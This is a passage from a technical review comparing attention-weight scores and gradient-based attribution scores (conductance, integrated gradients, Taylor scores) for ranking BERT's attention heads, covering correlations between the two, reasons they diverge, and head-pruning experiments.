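Cui and colleagues didn't calculate a correlation between the two columns, but Spearman's correlation is −0.59 and Kendall's tau is −0.47. The top three heads by attention are 8, 12 and 5, and the top three by attribution are 10, 1 and 3. With only 12 heads, a correlation of −0.59 is at the edge of what chance could plausibly produce, so it is weak evidence that the two measures rank heads in opposite orders. But it would be a surprising correlation if the two measures agreed closely.

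This is compatible with Cui and colleagues' report that attribution and attention showed consistent trends in all of their experiments, because those trends hold for averages over heads, not for every individual head. Averaged over the 12 heads, the match with the model's choice was well above 20% for both measures, at 45.9% for attention and 35.7% for attribution. Both measures also matched the model's choice better, on average, with links to the central concept than with links to CLS. Attention gave the opposite result only in head 3, while attribution gave it in heads 4, 5, 8 and 12.

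Both measures also predicted when the model would be right. The model was right 21% of the time when attention showed no head in the top layer linking the central concept most strongly to the correct answer, and 10% of the time when attribution showed none. It was right every time when attention showed all 12 heads making that link, and 85% of the time when attribution showed nine, the maximum observed for that measure. Two measures can therefore support the same conclusion about a model while identifying different heads as responsible.

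However, the attribution column has a problem. In the last layer, only the attention from CLS can affect the model's score, so the attribution for attention from the answer words should be zero. All five answers would then tie for every head, and if ties were always broken the same way, every head would have the same match rate. The published rates range from 23% to 52%, so the layer or the calculation probably differed from the description. Until someone repeats the experiment, −0.59 is only weak evidence of how attention and attribution rank BERT's heads.

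The scores also don't directly measure importance, because a head can agree with the model's choice without having influenced it. In the attention column, the last layer's attention from the answer words matched the choice up to 54% of the time, even though it could not have affected that choice.

### Comparisons of token pairs

The remaining comparisons test whether attention and attribution highlight the same connections between tokens. *Bert SQUAD Interpret2*, a tutorial for the attribution library Captum, is the closest of these to Neuron Conductance, since it uses LayerConductance to score every attention weight. Its BERT-base model answers questions by marking where the answer starts and ends in a passage. The tutorial uses a single example, the question "What is important to us?" with a one-sentence passage.

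In the last layer, the raw attention weights form diagonal stripes and are high for SEP. In the conductance maps for the start of the answer, these patterns disappear and a few pairs of words stand out, such as "what" and "it" in heads 2, 4, 9 and 12. The tutorial concludes by visual comparison that the attributions are more meaningful than the attention weights. It doesn't score individual heads, so it contains no ranking to compare.

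Part of this contrast comes from how the attributions are calculated and would appear whatever the model had learned. The target is the highest start score at any position in the text. In the last layer, that score depends only on attention from its own position, so the gradient is zero for attention from every other position. A diagonal stripe needs a value in every row, so it can't appear in that layer's attributions. The link between "what" and "it" is also odd, because the answer starts at "to". The link can appear in the last layer only if "what" or "it" had the highest start score at some point on the path from the baseline, which is made of padding tokens, to the real text.

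Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured how closely attention and attribution agree within each head of pre-trained BERT-base, using 1,800 examples from a dataset of sentence pairs. Their attribution method calculates how strongly a head's output responds to each token. For the vectors entering the head's own layer, attention and attribution agreed closely, with an average Pearson correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads. For the original words, the median correlation was below 0.25 in the last four layers. Neither result ranks the heads, because the attribution is for each head's own output and not for the model's prediction. A head could have a correlation of 1 even if its output had no effect on the prediction.

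The result most favourable to agreement comes from genomics. Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, trained models to recognize DNA sequences containing pairs of short patterns that they planted close together. They tried to recover the pairs from the attention weights, and then from an attribution method, the weights' integrated gradients. The attention and attribution matrices were highly similar and recovered the pairs about equally well. In longer sequences, attribution was sometimes less accurate and somewhat inconsistent. It was also about five times slower than raw attention in their deeper model.

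This comparison is between pairs of positions, and it can't rank heads because Jabeen and Ben-Hur merged them by taking the largest value at each pair. Their model also differs from BERT in ways that favour agreement. It has only one attention layer, and in the basic version everything that reaches the classifier passes through that layer. Lu, Wang and colleagues found in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* that a significant portion of the information in BERT bypasses the heads through the residual connections.

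Agreement between attention and integrated gradients on attention is also partly built in, because the method multiplies each attention weight by its average gradient. If all the gradients were equal, the attributions would be proportional to the weights and the correlation would be 1. But a head score that adds up the whole attribution matrix would then be the same for every head, because each row of attention weights sums to one. Attention and attribution can therefore correlate highly across token pairs without agreeing at all about heads. With equal gradients, a head score based on the largest entry, like Hao and colleagues', would instead rank first the head with the largest single weight, much as confidence tends to do.

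### Agreement among attribution methods

A low correlation between attention and attribution would mean less if attribution methods also disagreed with each other. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* includes a token-masking test on BERT-base that covers two versions of relevance propagation, integrated gradients, and attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers together and uses no gradients.

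| Method | Correlation with masking, short film reviews | Correlation with masking, longer film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relevance propagation with frozen attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On the short reviews, one attribution method tracked the effect of masking fairly well and another didn't track it at all, so the two can't have given similar scores, although these figures don't directly measure how well the methods agree with one another. A researcher who compared attention with integrated gradients could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who compared it with relevance propagation on the same model.

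AttnLRP's scores can also change with the order of multiplication. For two small digit-recognition networks that differed only in that order, its scores correlated at 0.79, while those from integrated gradients were identical. But the integrated gradients scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing single pixels, so their consistency doesn't show that they are more accurate.

Even with one attribution method, changing the loss can change which heads rank highest. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* rates the ranking from each loss by average precision, which is 1 if all the useful combinations of a head and a word relation come first. For EuroLLM 1.7B with five sentences of context, average precision was 0.54 when the loss compared the right word with wrong alternatives, and 0.005 when the loss used only the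 probability of the right word. The top entries of the two rankings must have been very different, even though both came from gradients on the same attention weights. The gap was much smaller for Qwen 2.5 on a task about missing verbs, at 0.48 against 0.36.

### Agreement across random seeds

Fine-tuning involves chance, because the classifier starts from random values and the training examples come in random order. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, fine-tuned BERT with several random seeds, pruned each copy using Michel and colleagues' gradient-based score, and checked whether the same heads and feed-forward blocks survived. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for complete agreement:

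$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average share of components on which two runs agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.1 and 0.3. If each run kept half of BERT's 144 heads, two runs would share 36 of their 72 surviving heads by chance, and about 40 to 47 with a kappa in this range.

Results from other models are mixed. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* ranked heads by the measured effect of disabling (ablating) them in a dense and a 75%-sparse version of one model. Over nine tasks, the two versions' top-ten lists shared only one head in total, close to the 0.88 expected by chance. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found more agreement across five training runs of a 16-head model that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. The same six heads had the largest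 ablation effects in every run, and only their order changed.

The stability of the particle model is hard to interpret. Heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so across runs that start from different random weights, the same function should appear in differently numbered heads. If the same head numbers recur across runs, the runs may have shared their starting weights. Fine-tuned copies of BERT all start from the same pre-trained weights, so it makes sense to match their heads by number, and the low kappa is therefore more striking.

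Attention and attribution rankings can, however, agree more closely with each other than rankings from different seeds do. Two copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds may rely on different heads, in which case even a perfect method would rank the heads differently. A comparison of attention with attribution uses a single model, and once the model and the texts are fixed, neither score involves any randomness. A correlation found in one fine-tuned copy may not hold in the next, so researchers should repeat the comparison over several seeds.

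The limit for a single model comes from the choice of texts. A researcher can estimate it by splitting the texts into two halves, ranking the heads on each half with the same score, and correlating the two rankings. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are these self-correlations for attention and attribution, and the errors in the two scores are independent, the observed correlation is approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

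For example, if attention has a self-correlation of 0.95 and attribution has one of 0.60, the two scores would correlate at only about 0.75 even if they agreed perfectly apart from noise. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then mean a true correlation of about 0.66. Using more texts raises both self-correlations, which reduces the disagreement caused by noise but not any real difference between the methods.

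## Why do the two kinds of ranking diverge?

An attention-based score depends only on how a head distributes its weights. An attribution score also depends on the value vectors, residual connections and all the later layers between those weights and the prediction, and on which output the researcher chooses to explain. Each of these can change the order of the heads.

### Value vectors of different lengths

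A large weight on a short value vector adds little to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this in pre-trained BERT-base, using 992 Wikipedia passages. They multiplied each value vector by the head's slice of the output projection and took the length of the result:

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x_j) = W^{(h)} v_j$$

Measuring after the projection makes heads comparable. If a head's value vectors were ten times longer and its projection shrank them tenfold, their length measured before the projection would be ten times larger, but the head's output would be the same.

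In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths $\|f(x_j)\|$ was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, in the second layer, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. For most tokens, length was almost uncorrelated with attention (Spearman correlation −0.06). But the correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods, −0.34 for CLS and −0.69 for SEP, so these tokens tend to have shorter vectors where they get more attention.

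Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but rarity was almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mostly by shortening their vectors, which scores based on attention weights cannot measure.

An example with two invented heads, whose token vectors all point the same way, shows how this affects a ranking. Head A gives 0.9 of its attention to a token whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to a token whose vector has length 1, so its output has length 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. Head B spreads its attention evenly over four tokens whose vectors have length 1, so its output has length 1. Confidence ranks A first, by 0.9 to 0.25, but B's output is more than five times as long.

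The length of B's output also depends on the directions of its four vectors. It would be 0.5 if the vectors were at right angles to one another and zero if they formed two opposite pairs.

The effect also shows up in real heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that scores based on the length of a head's output flag different heads as inactive than scores based on attention weights do. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) scored tokens instead of heads, and tested whether several scores could find the word that determines a grammatical form. For example, if the last word of "Many teenagers were helping themselves" is masked, BERT can use "teenagers" to choose "themselves" over "herself". Raw attention weights did worse than random numbers at finding such words, and accounting for vector lengths improved the results considerably.

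### Attention to SEP as idling

Clark and colleagues concluded that the heavy attention to SEP in BERT's middle layers is mostly a "no-op", meaning that a head attends to SEP when its function doesn't apply to the current word. For example, the eighth-layer head that links direct objects to their verbs mostly attends to SEP when the current word isn't a noun.

To test the idea, they computed the gradient of BERT's pre-training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to SEP becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small, so changing it slightly barely affects BERT's output. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found help explain why, since the gradient for an attention weight is small when its value vector is close to zero.

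Where a head puts its attention can matter even when the gradient is small. Attention to SEP keeps the head's output small, because taking 0.5 away from SEP means giving 0.5 to other tokens, whose vectors may be much longer.

The two rankings diverge when heads idle by attending to SEP, because confidence is high whether a head is idle or working. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its attention on a verb at one position in ten and 0.95 on SEP at the other nine. Its confidence is 0.95, the same as for a head that always links a word to its verb, but it passes on information only a tenth as often. Excluding SEP from the score lowers its confidence to between 0.095 and 0.14, which is closer to what it contributes.

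Pascual and colleagues instead traced the vectors at SEP back to the original words and concluded that BERT stores general context there, so a head that attends to SEP gathers information about the whole text. Clark and colleagues had doubted a similar explanation because the SEP positions put more than 90% of their attention on SEP tokens rather than gathering information from the text. Pascual and colleagues' measure also rescales the contributions to each output so that they sum to one. It can therefore show which words the information came from but not how much of it the head took, so it doesn't rule out that a head attending to SEP does almost nothing.

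*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, however, that a heavily attended token can dominate a head's output if its value vector is long. Excluding all heavily attended tokens from a score would therefore hide some active heads.

### Different weights, same output

Two heads can have different attention weights and still produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have value vectors with one number each: 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. Confidence, the largest weight, is 0.90 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. But the rest of the model receives the same output in both cases, so a score based on that output has to be the same for both.

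Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a BERT head's attention weights can change without changing its output whenever the input has more than 64 tokens, the length of the head's value vectors. For a 128-token input, each row of attention has 128 weights. Keeping the output and the sum of the weights fixed imposes at most 65 conditions, which leaves at least 63 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output.

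They therefore split the weights into a part that affects the output, called effective attention, and a part that doesn't. For inputs of fewer than 64 tokens, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention. As inputs grew towards 128 tokens, the correlation between the two fell. Effective attention also lacked ordinary attention's peak on SEP in the middle layers, which fits the idea that this attention doesn't affect the output.

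This result shows that confidence and entropy partly measure something that has no effect on the model. It doesn't show that a head's attention is arbitrary, because the head may be unable to compute the alternative weights from its queries and keys.

### Later layers and the choice of target

Even a long output has no effect if the rest of the model doesn't respond to it. Suppose that the logit difference rises by 1 for each unit of head A's output, but only by 0.1 for each unit of head B's. The ranking then changes again:

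| Score | Head A | Head B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.25 | A |
| Output length | 0.19 | 1.00 | B |
| Attribution, if the prediction responds equally to both | 0.19 | 1.00 | B |
| Attribution, if it responds a tenth as strongly to B | 0.19 | 0.10 | A |

In the last row, confidence and attribution both rank A first, but only by coincidence. Confidence ranks A first because A places a large weight on one token, even though that token contributes less than half of A's output. Attribution ranks A first because the later layers make little use of B. Agreement on a few heads is therefore poor evidence that attention weights reflect influence.

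A head's attribution score also depends on which output the researcher chooses to explain. Suppose a model labels pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. One head adds 2 to the logit for entailment, and another adds 1.5 to the logit for contradiction. Attribution ranks the first head higher for entailment and the second higher for contradiction. Each head's attention weights stay the same whichever label the researcher picks, because the model computes them before that choice.

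Results from translation show that adding vector lengths to the score doesn't solve this problem. Kobayashi and colleagues scored each head that links a translation to its source sentence by the average length of its weighted vectors. High-scoring heads tended to be better at matching source words to the word the decoder had just read, and worse at matching them to the word it was about to produce. The correlation between a head's score and its error rate was −0.44 for the first task and 0.56 for the second.

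Lu and colleagues directly measured how often attention and gradients pick the same head. They studied a small BERT with eight heads per layer on grammar tasks, and BERT-base on sentiment. For each word in the input, they searched for the most influential path through the model to the output. At each layer, the path passes through either a single head or the residual connection. A path's influence is the gradient, along that path, of the difference between the right and wrong answers' logits. This gradient is averaged over points between a baseline of mask tokens and the actual text.

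When a path went through a head, they checked whether the same head also had the largest attention weight for that pair of positions:

| Task | Same head | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, four versions | 57–59% | 12.5% |
| Reflexive pronouns, two versions | 46% and 53% | 12.5% |
| Sentiment (BERT-base) | 34% | 8.3% |

Attention did much better than chance, but on sentiment it picked a different head about two-thirds of the time. Lu and colleagues note that some agreement is built in, because the gradient through a head contains the attention weight as a factor. These figures are for single connections, so they don't show how well whole rankings of heads would agree.

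A researcher can make an attention-based score depend on the label by comparing texts with different labels. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues did this for the BERT-type search models MiniLM, MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026). They measured how strongly each head links words of the query to words of the passage, and how much this changes when the passage is relevant. They also ranked the heads by conductance, so theirs is the closest study so far to a comparison of BERT's heads by attention and Neuron Conductance.

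Of the ten heads with the highest conductance in each model, six in MiniLM, four in MonoBERT-base and five in MonoBERT-large also stood out in the attention comparisons. This shows some overlap but doesn't measure the correlation between two rankings. An ordinary confidence score, which ignores the label, could match conductance less closely.

The choice of target can also change a conductance ranking. The 2024 study by Vast and colleagues ranked units separately for relevant and non-relevant passages, and the last two layers stood out. The 2026 study used a different target, which was how much higher the model scored a relevant passage than a non-relevant one for the same query. No layer stood out in any of the models, and importance tended to fall with depth. The 2026 study also measured different units, so the target may not be the only reason the results differ.

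### Changes from a baseline

Confidence describes a head's attention on the actual text. Conductance describes what changes between the baseline and the actual text, and this makes it important where in the head a researcher measures it. When the input moves a small step along the path, the head output changes for two reasons:

$$do_i = \sum_j \big(\alpha_{ij}\,dv_j + v_j\,d\alpha_{ij}\big)$$

Conductance measured at a head's output includes the effects of changes in both the value vectors and the attention weights. In 2026, Vast and colleagues measured it at the attention weights, so their scores include only the effect of changes in those weights.

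The rankings differ most for heads with a fixed pattern. A head that always attends to the previous token relies on the tokens' positions, which can stay the same when padding replaces the words. Its attention weights then barely change along the path from the padding to the real input, so its conductance measured at those weights is close to zero, even if the model depends on the information the head copies. Such heads are among the most confident, so a ranking by confidence puts them near the top, while a ranking by conductance at the attention weights could put them near the bottom.

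The heads that scored highest in 2026 fit this explanation. An earlier study had identified eight of MiniLM's top ten as matching words in the query with words in the passage. Their attention depends on the words themselves, so it has to change when the words replace the padding.

Self-attention attribution doesn't have this limitation, because its path starts from zero attention and every pattern, fixed or not, changes along it. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree about the heads that attention-based scores rank highest.

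### Mixed positions

As text passes through BERT, each position takes in information from the others. Brunner and colleagues measured this with a method they call hidden token attribution. It takes the gradient of a vector inside the model, $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, with respect to each input token $x_i$, and converts the sizes of these gradients into shares:

$$c_{ij}^l = \frac{\|\partial e_j^l / \partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial e_j^l / \partial x_k\|}$$

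On 408 pairs of sentences, Brunner and colleagues found that a position's original token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. An even split over an average input of 58 tokens would give each token 1.7%, so the original token still contributed more than most. But in the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

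Even though the word's share is small, a simple linear transformation could recover the original token at 93% of positions in the last layer. The vector for "good" is still recognizable, but it also contains a lot of information about the rest of the sentence.

Attention-based scores such as confidence show how selective a head is only if each position represents one word. In the first layer, a head with a confidence of 0.9 puts 90% of its attention on one word. In the tenth, a head with the same score puts 90% on a position that already combines many words, so it is much less selective. Scores that count attention to a class of words, such as verbs, have the same problem.

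Mixing also explains a result from Pascual and colleagues, who applied this method to single heads. Attention agreed closely with attributions to the vectors entering a head's own layer, but in late layers it agreed poorly with attributions to the original words. The heads and their weights were the same in both comparisons, so the drop must come from the layers between the original words and the head.

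The close agreement is less informative than it seems, though. If the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient of a head's output with respect to the vector at position $j$ is $\alpha_{ij}$ times the head's value matrix. That matrix is the same for every position, so it cancels out when the gradient sizes are converted to shares, leaving exactly the attention weights. The two can differ only because the input also affects the weights. Kobayashi and colleagues make a related criticism that gradient sizes in general leave out the size of the vector the gradient applies to. Hidden token attribution therefore can't detect the short vectors at SEP, and a method that multiplies the gradient by the weight or the activation would agree less closely with attention.

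### The path around the heads

The residual connections carry much of the information in BERT past the heads. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, calculated how much of each position's new vector comes from other positions and how much from its own previous vector. The answer for BERT-base depends heavily on what the calculation includes:

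| What the calculation includes | Average share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, assuming the residual connection counts for half | 48.6% |
| Vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same, with layer normalization | 18.8% |

The last figure is an average over tokens and layers whose values range from 1.3% to 61.3%. The average falls as the model gets larger, from 37% in the smallest BERT tested to 15% in BERT-large.

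Within a layer, the heads at a given position all add to the same residual vector, so its length alone doesn't change their order, but it can change the order of heads in different layers. If two heads have the same attention weights and equally long outputs, but the residual vector is four times as long in one layer as in the other, Confidence gives both heads the same score, even though the head in the layer with the longer vector changes that vector much less relative to its length.

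These percentages leave out the feed-forward network that follows, which can amplify a small change. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, BERT appeared not to use the words that determine the correct grammatical form when scores included only the residual connection and layer normalization along with attention. The paper also set one token's value vectors to zero in a layer and measured how much the output of the whole layer changed, including the effect of the feed-forward network. By that measure, BERT did use those words. A head's small share of a vector therefore doesn't prove that the head has little influence.

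The influence patterns of Lu and colleagues, which trace influence on the prediction, show the same bypass. Across all their tasks, 75.4% of the steps in the most influential paths were residual connections and the rest were heads. In "The farmers that the assistant loves are old", with "are" masked, the information that "farmers" is plural travelled along residual connections until the last layer, where one head moved it to the masked position. An attention-based score also counts what the earlier heads did with "farmers", although the main path didn't use those heads.

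To check that these paths mattered, they kept only the parts of the model on paths that supported the right answer and set everything else to zero. Accuracy was between 56% and 89%. When they replaced each residual connection on those paths with all the heads at the same place, accuracy fell to between 48% and 58%, which is close to guessing.

The 75.4% figure probably overstates how much influence bypasses the attention heads. The search compares the residual connection with each head separately, so it can choose the residual connection even when the heads together carry more influence. In BERT-base, the selected paths also carried only about 1% of the positive influence on the sentiment task and 14% to 21% on the grammar tasks.

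### Opposite signs

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a head helped or hurt the prediction. In the grammar tasks, Lu and colleagues found that the subject pushed BERT towards the right form of the verb, while another noun between the subject and the verb pushed it towards the wrong one. Paths chosen by attention weight didn't distinguish these two effects.

Signed attributions can cancel. A head's conductance is a sum over its units, their positions and the input features, so it can be close to zero even if many of its terms are not. Suppose a head combines "not" and "bad" in a positive review that calls a film "not bad". If "not" contributes −0.5 to the head's effect on the positive label and "bad" contributes 0.6, the head's conductance is only 0.1. A head that contributes 0.2 through a single word ranks above it. Ranking the two heads by confidence, which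 is based on attention weights, could easily reverse that order.

Whether this cancellation is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to know. The total of 0.1 correctly measures the head's small net contribution to the prediction, but a researcher looking for the head that handles negation would miss it. Taking the absolute value of the total doesn't help, because the positive and negative scores have already cancelled. The separate scores that NeuronConductance gives for each word would reveal the cancellation.

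Cancellation can also happen inside an attention matrix, when the score is the conductance of the weights. Each row sums to one, so an increase in one weight means an equal decrease elsewhere. Suppose a position moves 0.5 of its attention from the passage to the query, and each unit of attention to either one raises the output by 1. The query's weights get a score of 0.5 and the passage's get −0.5. The head's total is correctly zero, because the output hasn't changed, but anyone who looks at the two scores separately will see two large effects.

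This may help explain a puzzling result in the 2026 study of search models. Vast and colleagues split each head's conductance according to which parts of the input it connects. In both MonoBERT models, the flow from the query to the first SEP ranked among the most important on average across datasets outside the training domain. Yet the feed-forward units with high conductance did little at the SEP positions, and blocking parts of the attention suggested that SEP carries little or no information about relevance. They concluded that the heads were probably using SEP to draw attention away from other tokens, and that conductance doesn't always find the units that matter. Idle attention can therefore distort attribution scores too, especially for parts of a head.

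Negative totals are harder to interpret. Vast and colleagues examined only the highest scores and have no explanation for what strongly negative ones mean. MiniLM has several heads that link the query and the passage more strongly when the passage is *not* relevant. None of them is in its top ten, but two heads with a similar pattern are in MonoBERT-base's top ten. Such heads can rank highly because the attribution target is the gap between the scores of a relevant and a non-relevant passage, so a head that lowers the non-relevant passage's score gets a positive attribution.

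### When the rankings should agree

For one position in a head, let $c_j$ be the amount that the prediction would rise if the head gave all its attention to token $j$ and the model responded linearly. The head's attribution at that position is then

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, c_j$$

If one token has a $c_j$ of 1 and all the others have 0, the attribution is the weight on that token, and it equals confidence whenever that weight is the largest. If all the tokens have the same $c_j$, every head gets the same attribution, whatever its confidence. If the largest weight falls on a token with a $c_j$ of 0, which may be SEP, the attribution can be close to 0 while confidence is close to 1. Confidence can substitute for attribution only if a few tokens hold most of the useful information, the confident heads attend to those tokens, and the information matters about equally in every head.

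Similar value vectors aren't enough, because their directions matter too. If they all have length 1 and point the same way, every head's output has length 1 and confidence predicts nothing. If they all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the length of the output is

$$\|o_i\| = \sqrt{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2}$$

which is 1 for a head that attends to one token and 0.5 for a head that spreads its attention over four. Focused heads then really do have larger outputs.

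Evidence from recurrent networks suggests that attention and attribution agree more when the vectors at different positions are distinct. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) trained recurrent text classifiers to keep these vectors from becoming too similar. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients by 65% on average, and integrated gradients showed a similar trend. The scores were for words, and the networks had no heads to rank, but BERT also has the problem of similar vectors at different positions.

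The best place to look for agreement is among the 12 heads of the last layer, using only the attention from CLS. All 12 add their outputs to the same vector, so the rest of the model processes them in the same way. Keeping inputs under 64 tokens would rule out most cases where different attention weights give the same output, and leaving SEP out of the attention score would remove most of the attention that has little effect on the output. The attribution should be for a single class and use the absolute value of each text's total. If the rankings still disagree under these conditions, the most likely cause is the value vectors. If they agree here but not across all 144 heads, the cause is more likely to be the residual connections and the layers between the heads and the output.

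## Which ranking better predicts what happens when heads are removed?

When researchers remove heads from BERT without retraining it, gradient-based rankings have predicted the loss of accuracy better than attention-based ones. But the attention-based rankings in these tests were often poorly specified or used to remove heads in an unusual order, and none of the tests includes Neuron Conductance. When researchers fine-tune the model after removing heads, the choice of ranking makes much less difference.

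### The removal test

A researcher can test a ranking by removing heads in order and measuring accuracy along the way, once starting from the bottom of the ranking and once from the top. If the ranking is good, accuracy stays high for a long time when the least important heads go first and falls quickly when the most important go first. A random ranking gives the same accuracy curve in both directions on average, so a wide gap between the two curves means the ranking contains information about importance.

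In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) ran this test on four video Transformers with 384 heads each, training a new linear classifier after each removal. In one of them, V-JEPA, removing the top quarter of the heads lowered action-recognition accuracy by 34.3 percentage points, while removing the bottom quarter raised it by 3.9 points.

### Attribution and attention on BERT-base

Hao and colleagues tested BERT-base on four classification tasks, removing either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked heads first. They removed the same number of heads from every layer, so their results show how well a score ranks heads within a layer but not across layers. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the two heads with the highest attribution in each layer, 24 of the 144. When they kept only those heads, they report nearly 97% accuracy, which is probably relative to the full model, since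 BERT-base doesn't normally reach 97% on any of these tasks. Accuracy changed less when they ranked heads by average attention.

Hao and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence against attention weights than it seems. They don't define the "average attention" they use to rank heads. If it is a plain average, it is the same for every head, so the ranking may be almost random. The attribution scores are also calculated using the correct labels, which aren't used to calculate attention weights. The experiment shows that self-attention attribution finds important heads, but not that it finds them better than confidence or entropy would.

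In a second experiment, they ranked all 144 heads together, using 200 examples, and compared self-attention attribution with the Taylor score. The two performed similarly overall but differed most clearly on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. With only 10% of the heads left, accuracy was about 60% for attribution and about 40% for the Taylor score, which is little better than the roughly one third expected from guessing. This experiment didn't include an attention-based ranking.

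Choi and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on BERT-base. They removed the same share of heads according to each score and averaged the results over eight language-understanding tasks. The unpruned model scored 86.80.

| Heads removed | Random | Entropy, most concentrated first | Taylor score | Taylor score and entropy combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.01 | 86.42 | 86.50 |
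| 30% | 79.59 | 73.64 | 84.47 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 66.44 | 79.50 | 81.43 |

The Taylor score did better than entropy at every pruning level, and at 30% and 50%, removing heads by entropy did worse than removing them at random. But this entropy ranking removes the most concentrated heads first, whereas a ranking by confidence would remove them last. The poor result therefore suggests that concentrated heads matter more than average, as people who rank by confidence assume. Choi and colleagues didn't report the opposite order, so their result doesn't show how well a ranking by confidence would do.

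The result also varies by task. With half the heads gone, removing concentrated heads first scored 10 points higher than random removal on QQP (detecting duplicate questions) but 18 points lower on MRPC (detecting paraphrases). On CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical), the model pruned this way scored exactly 50.00 with either 30% or 50% of its heads removed. The table appears to rescale correlations so that zero becomes 50. If so, the model did no better than guessing.

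The combined score, which protects heads with a high Taylor score or concentrated attention, did best in all three rows, but Choi and colleagues tuned the balance between its two parts for each task and amount of pruning, which gave it an advantage over the plain Taylor score. Over five random seeds, the combined score was ahead by 2.0 points on average when they removed half the heads, and CoLA accounted for more than two-thirds of that gain. When they removed 20%, it was slightly behind, at 84.49 against 84.82. Adding attention entropy may improve a gradient-based score, but not reliably.

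Lee and colleagues tested confidence in the usual direction, removing the least confident heads first. They worked through BERT-base one layer at a time and fine-tuned the model after each layer. These are the averages and standard deviations over five runs:

| Task | Random | Confidence | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 84.02 ± 1.12 | 83.70 ± 0.47 | 84.22 ± 0.33 |
| CoLA | 57.89 ± 0.90 | 57.69 ± 2.19 | 58.86 ± 0.64 |
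| RTE | 63.47 ± 1.29 | 64.26 ± 1.64 | 63.90 ± 0.00 |
| WNLI | 54.08 ± 2.14 | 55.77 ± 0.77 | 55.21 ± 1.84 |

The Taylor score did better than confidence on two tasks and worse on the other two, but the gaps are tiny. The 0.52-point gap on MRPC is about two of the 408 test examples, and the 0.56-point gap on WNLI is less than one of 71. Random removal did about as well as either score, so we can't tell from this experiment which one ranks heads better. Possible reasons are the small number of heads Lee and colleagues removed (20 of 144 on MRPC) and the fine-tuning.

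### Gradient norms and entropy in four models

Guo and Sheridan compared attention entropy with their own gradient score, a product of gradient sizes, on four models of the BERT family. Entropy did worse on all four, most clearly on BERT. When they reversed both rankings, removing the heads with the highest gradient scores first made accuracy fall sharply, while the reversed entropy ranking made it fall more slowly and erratically.

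Their main result is that BERT's accuracy on financial sentiment fell only from 96.82% to 90.08% with about a fifth of its heads left. Dividing the number of parameters they report removing from each model by the number per head gives the number of heads removed. For BERT, that is 23,025,600 divided by 196,800, or 117 heads.

| Model | Task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
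| BERT | Financial sentiment | 81% | 96.82% | 90.08% |
| ALBERT | MNLI | 25% | 84.48% | 77.76% |
| RoBERTa | Tweet sentiment | 64% | 87.80% | 86.40% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Language identification | 73% | 99.73% | 90.97% |

The losses in accuracy don't show which model tolerates pruning best, because the share of heads removed differs so much. ALBERT lost about as much accuracy as BERT with far fewer heads removed, though it was also doing a different task.

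The comparison with entropy has a serious confound. Guo and Sheridan recomputed the gradient scores after every removal, but they computed entropy only once, on the intact model. Removing heads changes the input to later heads, so it can change their attention. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026), a measure of how well heads keep their original routing was 0.70 after 30% of the heads were removed at random and 0.48 after 70% were. Once BERT has lost four-fifths of its heads, entropy scores from the intact model are probably well out of date. Recomputing both scores, or neither, would separate the benefit of using gradients from the benefit of updating the ranking.

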